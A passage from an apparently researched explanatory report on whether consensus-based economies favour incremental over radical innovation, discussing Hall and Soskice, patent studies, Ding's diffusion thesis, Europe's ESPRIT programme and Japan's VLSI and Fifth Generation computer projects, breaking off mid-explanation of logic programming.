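A state that cannot tell which new design will succeed may still make good use of one that others have proven. Some scholars therefore hold that consensus works well for adopting and refining a technology but poorly for starting one. Agreement among employers, unions and universities helps to train electricians or fit motors into existing factories. Needing that agreement makes it harder to replace the factories, because the people who have to agree own them or work in them.

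### Two ways of running an economy

The best-known argument for this position comes from *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), in which the political scientist Peter Hall and the economist David Soskice sort rich countries by how firms deal with workers, investors and one another. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, firms rely mainly on competitive markets and formal contracts. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, they rely more on associations, long-term relationships and reputation.

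Coordination in this sense differs from corporatist bargaining because firms can coordinate without government officials. But the associations through which German firms agree on training and standards are the ones a ministry would bargain with, so the argument bears on both.

Hall and Soskice expect the two kinds of economy to be good at different kinds of innovation. They define radical innovation as entirely new goods, substantial shifts in product lines or major changes to production, and incremental innovation as continuous small improvements to existing products and processes.

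A German machine-tool maker, for example, has workers with secure jobs and thorough technical training, so they can suggest improvements without fearing that these will eliminate their jobs. Its customers and suppliers expect to deal with it for years and tell it what goes wrong. Its investors know the company from the inside and will tolerate a bad year. All of this helps it make better machine tools each year.

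Now suppose a different technology makes the machine obsolete. The firm wants to hire fifty software engineers, but few are changing jobs. It cannot easily buy a company that has the technology, or lay off people whose skills no longer matter. Every group with a say in its decisions will consider how the change affects its own position. An American firm can hire people, buy companies and lay off workers more freely, and can abandon the project if it fails. But its employees have less reason to suggest improvements, and its competitors have less reason to share anything. Hall and Soskice cite estimates that American companies spent only 1 to 7% of their research money on collaborative work.

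Hall and Soskice used European patents from 1983–84 and 1993–94 in thirty classes of technology. For each class, they subtracted its share of the world's patents from its share of a country's patents. If machine tools made up 6% of German patents and 4% of all patents, Germany would score two points. Germany specialised in fields such as mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools, where they took progress to be mostly incremental. The United States specialised in fields such as biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications, where they took it to be radical. Each country specialised in almost exactly the fields where the other did not, and the pattern held in both periods.

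Some of that mirroring is arithmetic. If a country with many patents puts a larger share of them into semiconductors than the world as a whole does, the other countries combined must put in a smaller share. Comparing two countries also cannot establish whether the contrast is between types of economy or only between Germany and the United States. The method also labels whole fields, rather than individual inventions, as radical or incremental, so a trivial chip patent counts as radical and a brilliant new engine counts as incremental.

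### Does the pattern survive without the United States?

Mark Zachary Taylor took up these weaknesses in *Empirical evidence against varieties of capitalism's theory of technological innovation* (2004). He used patent data from 1963 to 1999 and weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, because an invention that changes its field should attract many citations. He also weighted scientific papers by citations. He rejected the theory's predictions and found that the evidence for them depended heavily on counting the United States among the liberal economies. This is a serious problem because the United States differs from Britain or Australia in many ways besides labour law. For instance, it has a huge home market, and its armed forces were the main early customers for computers.

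Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, extended Taylor's analysis by adding measures of how radical a patent is and comparing economies industry by industry. They concluded that Hall and Soskice's claim fails as a general rule but holds in a substantial number of industries and on one important dimension of radicality. Liberal economies were more radical in some high-technology industries, and coordinated economies were more radical in some medium-technology ones. Their 2007 working paper had rejected the claim outright.

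Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017), in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. A country can specialise in what it exports, in the fields where it patents, or in breakthroughs within a field. Meelen and colleagues counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was among the 10% most cited in its sector over three years. They compared fifteen countries, allowing for income and openness to the world. They split the coordinated economies into a stable group of six, including Germany and Japan, and a group of four (the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden) that had liberalised some labour or financial rules.

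The table gives the gap in high-technology specialisation between the stable coordinated countries and the liberal ones. The specialisation index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is average. The last column treats the United States separately and compares the coordinated countries with Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia. An asterisk marks gaps that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Specialisation in | Years | Gap | Gap with the United States separate |
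|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 1991–98 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Exports | 2000–07 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Fields of patenting | 1991–98 | −0.23* | −0.20* |
| Fields of patenting | 2000–07 | −0.18* | −0.15* |
| Breakthrough patents | 1991–98 | −0.18* | −0.19* |
| Breakthrough patents | 2000–07 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

A country at −0.2 on patenting puts about two-thirds as much of its effort into high technology as the average country. That gap barely shrinks when the United States is treated separately, so Taylor's objection does not eliminate it. The export gap of the 1990s does vanish, but it was never statistically solid. The gap in breakthroughs held in the 1990s however the United States was treated, then faded.

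The four liberalised countries are harder for the middle position to explain. In 2000–07 they were more specialised in breakthrough patents than the liberal economies were, by about 0.12 in high-technology sectors and 0.10 in medium-technology ones. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are also among the countries Ornston credits with turning old corporatist habits to new industries. National averages cannot show whether their results came from the bargaining, the liberalising, or a mixture in which unions and employers kept talking while capital and labour moved more freely.

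So the patent data support a narrower claim than Hall and Soskice made. Firms in the most coordinated countries tend to stay out of high-technology fields, but there is little lasting evidence that they do worse in the fields they enter. Meelen and colleagues also cite Herrmann's comparison of pharmaceutical projects in Britain and Germany, which found no significant difference in how ambitious firms were. All of this evidence concerns manufacturing, and the figures stop in 2007.

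### The technology may decide what kind of coordination works

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt had argued a decade earlier that a national style of government explains too little, because a country can succeed in one sector and fail in another. In *Industrial governance structures, innovation strategies, and the case of Japan* (1991), he suggested that the right way to organise an industry depends on two properties of its technology. He took these properties from Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems and Oliver Williamson's work on why firms do some things themselves and buy others.

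One property is coupling, meaning how tightly the parts depend on each other. In a nuclear power station, a change to the cooling system forces changes in much of the rest, and the equipment is worth little anywhere else. A software firm can drop a module, rewrite it or reuse it in the next program. The other property is how well engineers understand the way the parts interact. If they understand it poorly, development is uncertain, and nobody can draw up a reliable schedule. Put together in simplified form, the argument looks like this:

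| | Well-understood development | Uncertain development |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Many competing firms (early textiles) | Small teams in close contact with users (software) |
| **Tight coupling** | Large firms with patient finance (steel, railways) | Joint programmes with state money (nuclear power, aerospace) |

A five-year agreement has a different effect in each cell of the scheme. In steel, it lets a firm build a mill knowing that a railway will carry the output. In nuclear power, it spreads a risk that no single company would take. In software, it commits money to a list of products that will look wrong in eighteen months, whereas a dozen unconnected teams would have tried a dozen things and abandoned ten. Japan did much better in computer hardware than in software, which fits the scheme, as would Scott Callon's charge that planning in the Japanese computer projects was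 rigid.

Kitschelt offered these as hypotheses and did not test them rigorously. They also support the middle position less than they first seem to. In the bottom right cell, the technology is new and uncertain, and collective effort is an advantage. Kitschelt observes that American industrial policy worked in aerospace, nuclear power and microelectronics, where politicians could invoke the national interest. But in those cases the government was mostly buying or paying for the work and did not need everyone's agreement.

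The scheme may be most useful for showing that a general-purpose technology is spread across all four cells. A chip factory is tightly coupled and extremely expensive. Training a frontier AI model also takes a lot of specialised hardware at once, and its developers cannot fully predict what the finished model will do. An accounting tool that uses the model costs little to try or abandon. A national agreement could plausibly speed up the construction of power lines and data centres while slowing down the accounting tools, so a single verdict on "consensus and AI" would be wrong about at least one of them.

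### Why spreading might matter more than inventing

Coordinated economies could still come out ahead even if they were only good at adopting what others invent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology furthest pulls ahead, even if the key inventions came from elsewhere. The usual account holds instead that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits. In his view, a general-purpose technology raises productivity only when a wide range of industries adopt it and reorganise around it, which takes decades.

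A country can gain more by spreading a technology than another gains by inventing it, but this depends on how many firms in each country adopt it. Suppose two countries each produce 100. The leading country invents a technology that raises the output of any firm using it by 15%, but only 20% of its firms adopt it, so it gains 3. It earns another 2 from selling the technology abroad, for a total of 5. The other country gets an older version that adds only 10%, but 60% of its firms adopt it, so it gains 6. If 40% of firms in the leading country had adopted the technology, its total would have been 8.

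In Ding's account, wide adoption depends mostly on training. A country needs many competent engineers, not just a small scientific elite, and institutions that connect them to the industries that could use the technology. He calls this skill infrastructure. Common standards also help, because a technician trained in one factory can then work in another. Around 1900 German firms led the world in chemicals, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of their economy, with the help of many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But American businesses computerised more widely, and American universities trained far more people in software.

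This seems to favor a state whose bargaining supports training and standards better than it supports invention. German employers and unions negotiate vocational training well, and Hall and Soskice observe that American industries seldom have associations able to agree on a standard.

But the countries that spread new technologies most successfully in Ding's account were Britain in the first industrial revolution and the United States in the next two. Both were liberal market economies, while Germany and Japan came second. Hall and Soskice offer a possible reason. German apprenticeships teach skills for one industry, and large Japanese companies train people for their own group of firms, whereas American schools and universities teach general skills that people take from job to job. Networks built around an industry may be excellent at moving a technique from one car-parts maker to the next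 but poor at moving it from cars to hospitals, as a general-purpose technology must. Hall and Soskice did expect Japanese company groups, which cut across industries, to be good at moving techniques between them, which is hard to reconcile with Ding's account of Japanese computing.

The middle position thus assumes that countries that bargain well also spread technology well, but its supporters seldom test this. Early figures on AI give the assumption some support. In Eurostat's 2025 survey of firms with ten or more employees, 20% of firms in the European Union used AI. Denmark came first with 42%, followed by Finland with about 38% and Sweden with 35%. All three have strong unions and employers' associations. But they are also rich and highly educated, with good broadband, and Meelen and colleagues classed all three as liberalised, so bargaining may not be the cause.

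A firm that says it uses AI doesn't necessarily work any differently, either. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to chatbots and matched their answers to official pay records. When employers encouraged chatbot use, the share of workers using them rose from 47% to 83%. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Still, the result resembles the textile mills that bought electric motors but kept their overhead shafts. Employers' encouragement spread the tool quickly, but on Hall and Soskice's argument, consensus would slow the reorganisation of work around it.

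### Whether wide use leads to invention

The distinction between spreading a technology and leading it would matter less if the technology's heavy users became its inventors. One reason to expect this is Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument that chip makers and software firms spur each other to innovate. A country could then start by adopting the technology and reach the frontier later.

But if a thousand Danish firms build their work around an American AI model, their fees and complaints go to a laboratory in California. Denmark keeps the knowledge of how to apply the model to shipping or pig farming. That knowledge can be valuable, and some of it will be inventive, but it improves the core technology at home only if someone in Denmark makes that technology. A small country that buys its models abroad should expect feedback mainly in the things it builds on top of them.

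Hall and Soskice's reasoning points to a further limit, because customers tend to suggest refinements to suppliers they have known for years. Figures from Meelen and colleagues allow a rough check. The correlation between a country's export strength in a sector and its share of breakthrough patents there was only 0.14 (1 would be perfect correlation). The correlation between specialising in a field of patenting and producing breakthrough patents in it was only slightly higher, at 0.23. Exports measure production rather than use, so this evidence is indirect, but if doing a lot of something strongly encouraged breakthroughs in it, the correlations ought to have been higher.

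Drawing on evolutionary economics, Meelen and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs involve a good deal of luck and turn up in many places, while institutions do more to determine which ones lead to further work. On this view, a government's training schemes and standards cannot produce a breakthrough, but they affect whether a local one has enough engineers and customers to grow.

American history suggests that the feedback can be very slow. The United States was the foremost adopter of machinery around 1900, when much of the best science was still European, but it became the clear scientific leader only around the middle of the century. By then refugees from Europe and wartime research funding had also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from its mechanical engineers.

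## Who writes the plan: Europe's ESPRIT computing programme

ESPRIT was a computing research programme through which the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, tried to catch up with American and Japanese makers. Twelve large electronics companies helped to draft the plan and then received much of the money. But officials had been working on the same problem before the companies met, and the companies had their own reasons for claiming the plan as theirs, so ESPRIT is a less clear case of government ratifying industry's plan than it first appears.

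Europe's position was weak. Eight in ten personal computers sold there came from the United States and nine in ten video recorders came from Japan. The House of Lords (1985), the upper chamber of the British parliament, heard in a debate on ESPRIT that Community firms made only 10% of world sales in information technology and 40% of sales in their own market. Governments had spent years supporting national champions without closing the gap.

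### From joint factories to joint laboratories

Étienne Davignon, a Belgian, was in charge of industry at the European Commission, the Community's executive, which had few people who understood chips. Commission officials had already proposed a Community computing programme in 1976, without properly consulting industry. The French and German governments attacked it as a rival to their own schemes, members of the European Parliament complained about the lack of consultation, and governments eventually approved a much smaller version.

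According to *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* (Salén and Ballor, 2026), which draws on Davignon's papers, he wrote to the heads of large electronics firms in 1979, including Siemens, Philips and Olivetti, to ask for advice. He also consulted the president of IBM's European business, who suggested copying the Business Roundtable, a club of American chief executives. Davignon took up the idea but left out IBM, whose dominance the European firms all opposed. By early 1980 he was chairing regular meetings with the heads of the Community's twelve largest electronics firms: three British, three French, three German, two Italian and one Dutch. According to *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992), however, Davignon met a group of ten firms in February 1980 and the full twelve only in late 1981.

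According to van Walsum-Stachowicz (1994), in *Corporate Diplomacy and European Community Information Technology Policies*, this Round Table first discussed making products together, a more ambitious aim than joint research. Joint production proved hard to organise from above, partly because the companies did not want to share information, and they concluded that it could only grow naturally between pairs of firms. They turned instead to research at such an early stage that nobody had a product to protect. All twelve companies could take part in this research, and it was compatible with the Community's competition law.

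Early-stage research also suited the Commission, which had no treaty power to run an industrial policy. Officials called the work "precompetitive", which the law establishing ESPRIT defined as five to ten years from commercial use. A Commission official gave Sandholtz a better definition: "Anything two companies are willing to do together." That definition excluded any work that a company wanted to keep to itself.

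The companies wrote most of the detailed plan in 1982. A steering committee of their research directors worked with Commission officials to choose five fields: advanced chips, software, advanced information processing, office automation and computer-controlled manufacturing. About 100 employees of the twelve firms then worked out the details in five technical panels. One executive described a day when each company took a room in his firm's offices and executives went from room to room, pairing up to find projects they could share, which later became the pilot phase. More people joined over time, and an adviser to the Commission eventually counted 400 technologists from industry and 150 from universities and other laboratories.

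The Council of Ministers, where member governments vote, approved ESPRIT's pilot phase in December 1982 with a budget of 11.5 million ECU, the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced at one to one. In February 1984 it approved a first full phase with 750 million ECU over five years. Participants normally had to match the Community's money with their own.

### Whose programme it was

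Derek Roberts, technical director of the British company GEC, told a parliamentary inquiry in London that Brussels officials had not forced ESPRIT on the firms: "it is our programme." He added that the twelve firms had an advantage in the first round. His testimony strongly supports the ratification view.

Sandholtz gives a reason to be careful with such statements. A group of Commission officials began forecasting technological change in 1978 and, from 1980, commissioned studies of Europe's long-term needs in computing research. Officials used these studies to persuade the companies that they needed to cooperate. They then had to keep the studies out of view, because national ministries would trust a plan more if their own leading companies had written it. Roberts was therefore repeating the account that had helped the companies win approval. He may well have believed it, since the companies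 did most of the detailed drafting.

The companies lobbied hard. Executives visited ministries in Paris, and a French official recalled that officials listened when the country's three largest electronics firms all liked an idea. British ministers also had a domestic reason to agree. A minister told the House of Commons (1984) that British participants had joined 21 of the 38 pilot projects and led 11 of them.

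All the governments accepted the technical content, but they bargained over money and procedure. Germany and Britain held up approval for months because of a wider dispute about the Community's budget. Smaller countries, which had no giant electronics firms, feared they would gain little. Led by Belgium, they secured a quarter of the funds for smaller projects.

Davignon's papers, however, show him resisting the twelve companies. The companies wanted a larger share of the money and worried that an open competition for projects would weaken their plans. Davignon insisted on judging proposals "on technical merit". In March 1982 he told his staff that working with the twelve must not mean excluding research institutes, universities and other firms. These groups later gained seats on ESPRIT's advisory board. The companies replied that only they were large enough to do the research and train the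 engineers, and they called smaller firms "poachers".

His resistance was limited. Round Table companies held about half of the sixteen seats on the purely consultative advisory board. They also had a separate steering committee that outlined the work programme each year, although the Commission officially drew it up, according to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in the EU's research database. A British executive told Sandholtz that widening the advisory board had been politically necessary, because ESPRIT could not look like a subsidy for Europe's biggest electronics houses. The university seats may therefore have protected the twelve companies as much as they constrained them. When the Council of the European Communities (1988) renewed the programme, the ministers credited industrial users and scientists,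 as well as the electronics industry, with helping to set the work programme.

The companies' share of the money is easier to establish, although the figures for the pilot phase look inconsistent. Van Walsum-Stachowicz reports that the twelve won more than 80% of the contracts but 70% of the funding, and Sandholtz also puts their funding at about 70%. According to a March 1983 memo found by Salén and Ballor, the twelve had submitted 27 proposals. The 21 that were shortlisted accounted for more than 70% of the budget. Even if all 21 succeeded, they would make up only 55% of the 38 pilot projects. But companies could also join projects that others had proposed, which probably explains the twelve's higher share of contracts.

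| The twelve companies' share | Pilot phase (1983) | First phase (from 1984) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | over 80% of contracts | 70% of projects |
| Community funding | about 70% | 50% |

These shares are large, but Brian Oakley, who ran Britain's own computing research programme, estimated that the twelve companies accounted for more than 70% of information technology manufacturing in Europe. Their pilot funding was thus roughly in proportion to their size, and their first-phase funding was below it. Small and medium-sized firms received 14%. The twelve seem to have gained more from choosing what the money was for than from receiving a disproportionate share of it.

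### What the money did to the firms' own plans

A 1985 survey partly substitutes for the companies' own budgets from before the talks. An independent review board sent questionnaires to 477 participants, and 238 replied. Of those, 70% said they would be doing the same work without ESPRIT but at a reduced level, and 24% said they would not be doing it, which leaves at most 6% who would have done all of it anyway.

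This suggests that ESPRIT mostly paid for extra work. But the respondents were receiving a subsidy that they hoped governments would renew, and "at a reduced level" covers different cases. If a project costs 10 and the Community and the firm pay 5 each, a firm that would otherwise have spent 3 and a firm that would otherwise have spent 7 could both truthfully give this answer. The first now spends 2 more of its own money. The second spends 2 less, although the total amount of work in its project has still grown by 3.

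About 85% of respondents said ESPRIT had made their objectives more ambitious, but only 30% said it had speeded up their research, and 33% said it had slowed it down. Working with foreign partners meant more travel and coordination, which added 10 to 20% to project costs.

The sums were also small compared with what the companies already spent. The Commission calculated that the first phase, including the participants' half, would amount to 6% of the Community industry's research spending on information technology, so the public contribution was about 3%. Robb Wilmot, head of the British computer maker ICL, suspected that about half the Round Table firms wanted only the money and had no intention of cooperating. The companies later proposed tripling the work in the second phase, which would have meant paying half of a much larger bill themselves. That is a stronger sign of interest than a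 survey answer, though a firm would also want a larger subsidy if the money replaced its own spending. Governments approved 1.6 billion ECU of the 2.2 billion that the proposal required.

The final review of the first phase found that the early work plans had not covered the technologies most relevant to the big firms' core businesses, even though those firms had drafted the plans. The companies seem to have kept their most important projects out of the programme. If so, the bargain could hardly have steered those projects, but it did not ratify them either, which counts against the simplest version of the ratification view.

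### How the companies lost influence

To find out whether the Round Table kept its influence, Van Walsum-Stachowicz studied "perceived" influence. In 1993 she interviewed 47 people from the Community's institutions, national governments, companies and industry associations, whom she chose from policy documents, staff directories and other interviewees' suggestions. She asked them how much the companies had mattered compared with other factors, and how this had changed. She used interviews because she did not accept a match between policy and the companies' wishes as proof of influence. She also doubted that a statistical model could separate the companies' influence from other causes, since lobbying can take years to have an effect and may by then have merged with officials' own thinking.

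By this measure, the Round Table dominated ESPRIT's design, approval and early operation but had lost much of its influence by the early 1990s. One official thought its influence had disappeared after 1987. As she acknowledges, few of the interviewees had taken part in the early decisions, and the rest relied on what others had told them. Most of the big European firms were also losing money on computers and chips by 1990, and interviewees who knew this may have remembered the early 1980s as better than they were.

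Her comparison rests on documents as well as memory, because the Commission published a new policy for the industry in 1991. In July 1990 it had invited the heads of the largest European firms to discuss the policy, but officials then drafted the White Paper themselves, with only informal contact with industry. One official called it "a paper written by bureaucrats". The Round Table circulated its own proposals at about the same time, so we can compare what the companies wanted with what they got.

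The companies wanted protection until foreign markets opened, and limits on the subsidies that member governments paid to attract foreign-owned factories. They also wanted European-owned firms to get first consideration in building new Europe-wide data networks, and looser competition rules so that those firms could build the networks together. Officials included the networks in the White Paper, along with training, better-targeted research and fairer access to foreign markets, but left out all four of the companies' requests.

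The two plans dealt with the same industry and came from the same Commission, and the one officials drafted was further from the companies' wishes. This supports the idea that whoever writes the draft has an advantage. But in 1991 the companies were also asking for something governments found harder to agree on. Governments could easily agree on early-stage research, whereas Britain, Ireland, Spain and Portugal had attracted many foreign-owned factories and opposed discriminating against them. The industry was also divided, with European chip makers wanting to keep a 14% tariff on imported chips and European computer makers, who had to buy chips, wanting to abolish it. In February 1991 the Round Table expelled ICL because the Japanese company Fujitsu had bought it.

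The remaining companies still accounted for most of Europe's home-grown production and knew much more about the technology than officials did. The ratification view relies on these advantages, but they were not enough. The companies also needed to agree with one another, and they needed governments that thought a European-owned industry was worth paying for. By the early 1990s many governments doubted this, since public money had not stopped the companies from losing money and cutting jobs.

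Officials also got little of what they wanted. In November 1991 the Council of Ministers called for swift action on the White Paper, and went further than officials had on access to foreign markets. Two years later, the only concrete result on market access was an office that collected information about unfair trading practices. The Round Table lobbied for faster progress, but the member governments, which could still veto a plan written by officials, could not agree.

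The White Paper helped to change the research. Officials planning the next programme consulted banks, car makers, drug companies and other computer users, whereas they had once dealt almost exclusively with the twelve. Information technology's share of the Community's research budget also fell, from 30% in the programme that began in 1987 to 18% in the one adopted in 1994, although its funding rose slightly.

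### Thirty per cent of the world market

The Commission set ESPRIT an ambitious ten-year goal, which was for European companies to win a share of the world information technology market equal to Europe's share of demand, or about 30% by the Commission's estimate. Europe made only about 10% of the world's chips and computers in 1980, and by 1990 it had done little more than hold its position. Imports rose from about half to two-thirds of the chips bought in Europe, and from nearly 30% to 37% of the computers. In 1990 Siemens took over the nearly bankrupt German computer maker Nixdorf, Philips pulled out of a prestigious memory-chip project, and Fujitsu agreed to buy ICL.

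Van Walsum-Stachowicz lists several reasons why ESPRIT could not have restored the industry's competitiveness. Research is only part of what makes a company competitive. The budget was small, and the Commission spread it over many projects. The work was years away from the market and often marginal to the companies' strategies, and approval was too slow for a fast-changing industry. Two of these weaknesses came directly from the bargain that made the programme possible. The companies had refused joint production and kept their core work to themselves, which left early-stage research they didn't mind sharing.

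Margaret Sharp and John Peterson, political scientists whom Salén and Ballor cite, are harsher, arguing that ESPRIT favoured "lazy" national champions over new companies and that Europeans too readily treated laboratory breakthroughs as a substitute for efficient manufacturing and aggressive marketing. A 1992 independent review of the second phase was more favourable about the research but found that large companies in particular still needed to link it more closely to product development.

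The missed target is only weak evidence against the research itself, though. Public money worth about 3% of the industry's research spending was unlikely to triple Europe's market share, which might have fallen without the programme. Davignon also needed a large promise to win over ten governments, so the target may have reflected salesmanship as much as analysis.

### What ESPRIT did change

European firms had rarely cooperated on computing research before 1980, although governments had tried for two decades to arrange it. In the 1985 survey, 97% of respondents rated cooperation within their projects as good or very good. In the House of Lords debate, Lord Kings Norton credited ESPRIT with triggering a three-way agreement between ICL, Siemens and the French computer maker Bull. But European companies were already forming more alliances in the early 1980s because research was becoming more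 expensive. ESPRIT probably sped up this change and steered firms toward European partners when they might otherwise have chosen American or Japanese ones.

It is easier to credit ESPRIT with an effect on technical standards. Choosing a shared standard is a coordination game like the one described earlier. IBM was about ten times the size of its nearest competitor in the European computer market, so none of the twelve could expect to impose a format alone. ESPRIT participants developed a common format for office documents that combined text, images and sound, and a set of common interfaces for software tools that worked on different makers' computers. Both became standards used outside the programme. The largest project, on the design of computer-controlled factories, had twenty partners.

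The Commission of the European Communities' *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technology* (1992) lists 721 major results from ESPRIT by the middle of that year. Of these, 417 had contributed directly to products or services, 232 were tools and methods in use outside the programme, and 72 were contributions to international standards. One of the results was the ARM processor from the British company Acorn, which Apple chose for its Newton pocket computer. The Commission's count cannot show how much the companies would have achieved without the subsidy.

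Even on standards, it is hard to say whether the firms or the Commission led. Siemens suggested common technical standards to the Commission in 1978, and officials made them part of their strategy in 1979. Both sides wanted them, and the Commission contributed by bringing competitors together and paying half the cost of the work. Judging by their record before 1980, the firms might not have managed this by themselves.

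ESPRIT's largest legacy may be administrative. It was the biggest industry-specific part of the Community's first framework programme, which had a research budget of 3.8 billion ECU for 1983 to 1987. Horizon Europe, the framework programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of €94.1 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Salén and Ballor trace the EU's later research policy to ESPRIT, which gave the Commission a way to support industry when it had no legal power to run an industrial policy.

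The companies' preferences meanwhile changed. In 1994, after the Round Table had dissolved, Industry Commissioner Martin Bangemann assembled a group of business leaders to advise on Europe's "information society". It included six representatives of the original twelve companies, which had lobbied for ESPRIT in 1982, and Davignon, who by then chaired a large Belgian holding company. The group advised governments to rely on markets and said that its approach did not require more public money or subsidies.

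## When the state's plan differs from industry's: Japan's computer projects

Japan offers a better test than ESPRIT of what happens when officials want research that companies do not, because ESPRIT's companies drafted most of the programme themselves. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organised two computer projects in succession with many of the same firms. In the first, from 1976 to 1980, five electronics companies worked on very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which fit far more circuits onto a piece of silicon. All five expected to need these chips. In the second, the Fifth Generation project, officials and academics set out in 1982 to invent a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, but most of the companies saw little prospect of selling products based on it.

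MITI had long made plans that computer makers resisted. In *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, Shimamoto (2021) describes how its proposals for a single state-sponsored computer company, and for a few groups of firms, failed because of private opposition. The ministry settled for letting firms cooperate on development and sales while competing in production. Shimamoto judges that this compromise helped establish a Japanese computer industry.

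### A shared goal and an unwanted laboratory

In the mid-1970s the whole Japanese industry was worried about IBM, which was rumoured to be planning a "future system" built on VLSI chips for 1978 or 1980. Several people have a claim to the idea of a joint response. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, credits Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor who led an industry association's board on electronic materials. The board's December 1974 report urged companies to work together. Tanaka recalled that Japan was just starting to produce memory chips holding about a thousand bits when news of a million-bit chip arrived from the United States.

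Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), based on interviews with participants and the project's internal records, gives more of the credit to politicians. In 1975 leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the companies share one laboratory. One of them, Tomisaburo Hashimoto, said, "We have too many computer makers in Japan to cope with the monster, IBM." All the computer makers objected at first, because they wanted subsidies they could use as they wished. MITI was skeptical too, because it expected the companies to resist. In 1971 it had pushed six of them into three pairs, and even the paired companies had cooperated little.

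The politicians largely got their way. They had the pairs regrouped into two larger teams and insisted on the joint laboratory. Oki Electric, which was in financial trouble, was left out. The other five (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) complained but accepted the arrangement to get the money. The companies and the state agreed on the goal, but the state used its money to change how the companies pursued it.

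The bargaining continued inside the project. The companies' presidents sat on a board that met two or three times a year and decided little. Their vice presidents and managing directors met monthly and made the final decisions, while department managers on two specialist committees met more often to handle research topics, people and money. The companies needed half a year to agree on a site for the laboratory, a wing of NEC's research centre. Choosing the research topics took about a year. Academics and Yasuo Tarui, a government engineer who became the laboratory's manager, led those talks, and an industry association mediated. The project's managing director, a retired MITI official called Masato Nebashi, recalled that the companies did not hide their hostility or their selfish aims.

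The five companies ended up with topics they could all share. The joint laboratory worked mainly on drawing finer lines on silicon and growing purer crystals. The two groups did more applied work in separate laboratories at the companies. In *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui told the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan that his laboratory left out design techniques because they were too close to products. ESPRIT's companies later set much the same limit on their joint research.

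About 100 researchers worked in the joint laboratory, most of them for the full four years. Tarui chose them himself, listing promising engineers, most of them under 40, and asking the companies to lend them. He mixed the companies within each of six research teams, although the team leader's company usually supplied most of its members. Nebashi spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints, a practice one participant called "management by whisky".

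### What the chip project added

The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the state supplied about 30 billion in interest-free loans. METI, as the ministry is now called, gives figures of 73 billion and 29 billion. The companies had to repay the loans, so if they repaid in full, the subsidy was the interest they saved.

Sakakibara reports that the project's annual spending was two or three times what the five companies might have spent on semiconductor research by themselves. Spending averaged 17.5 billion yen a year, so the companies would have spent roughly 6 to 9 billion on their own. They contributed about 10 billion a year to the project. If the estimate is right, the companies spent at least a little more of their own money than they would have otherwise, so public money did not simply replace private money. But this is one estimate, and the companies could have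 moved existing work into the group laboratories and counted it as part of the project.

By 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. They had also worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. Tarui thought Japan had caught up with IBM and, in electron-beam work, probably overtaken it. The project filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory.

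The companies divided the laboratory's machines among themselves, and all the researchers returned to their employers. IBM's Japanese subsidiary hired Nebashi. The project may have made more difference to suppliers. About fifty other companies, including Canon, Olympus and Toppan Printing, helped make experimental equipment for the laboratory. Foreign producers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway as the domestic industry grew, but the chip makers had been buying from the Americans and had no obvious reason of their own to build up a Japanese equipment industry.

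American chip makers complained that the project was unfair, and in January 1980 MITI agreed to license the patents to them. Yet the sums spent were not extraordinary. The head of Texas Instruments said his company could afford as much alone, and Bell Laboratories was reportedly putting 1,500 people and $117 million into VLSI. Sakakibara attributes the project's success partly to timing. By the mid-1970s there were plenty of ideas for making finer chips, and the main job was to test them systematically, which 100 people in one place could do well. The target was also clear, because everyone knew which company they were chasing. Evans's Korean officials had also done well under these conditions, which are those of catching up.

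### Why logic looked like the future

MITI wanted its next project to be original. Foreigners often accused Japan of living off imported ideas, and a project at the frontier of computer science would counter that charge. MITI spent two years studying the options and in 1982 set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with Kazuhiro Fuchi leading its research.

One of the planners' two bets was on parallel computing, in which many processors share a task. Nearly all computers then followed a design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a single processor carries out one instruction after another. The planners believed that computers built this way would always be too slow to reason, translate or understand speech.

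The other was logic programming. In an ordinary program, the programmer lists the steps the computer must take. In a logic program, the programmer supplies facts and rules, then asks a question. Take a railway:

- Fact: a train runs from Tokyo to Nagoya.
- Fact: a train runs from Nagoya to Kyoto.
- Rule: you can get from one city to another if a train runs directly between them.
- Rule: you can also get there if a train runs to some third city and you can get to your destination from there.

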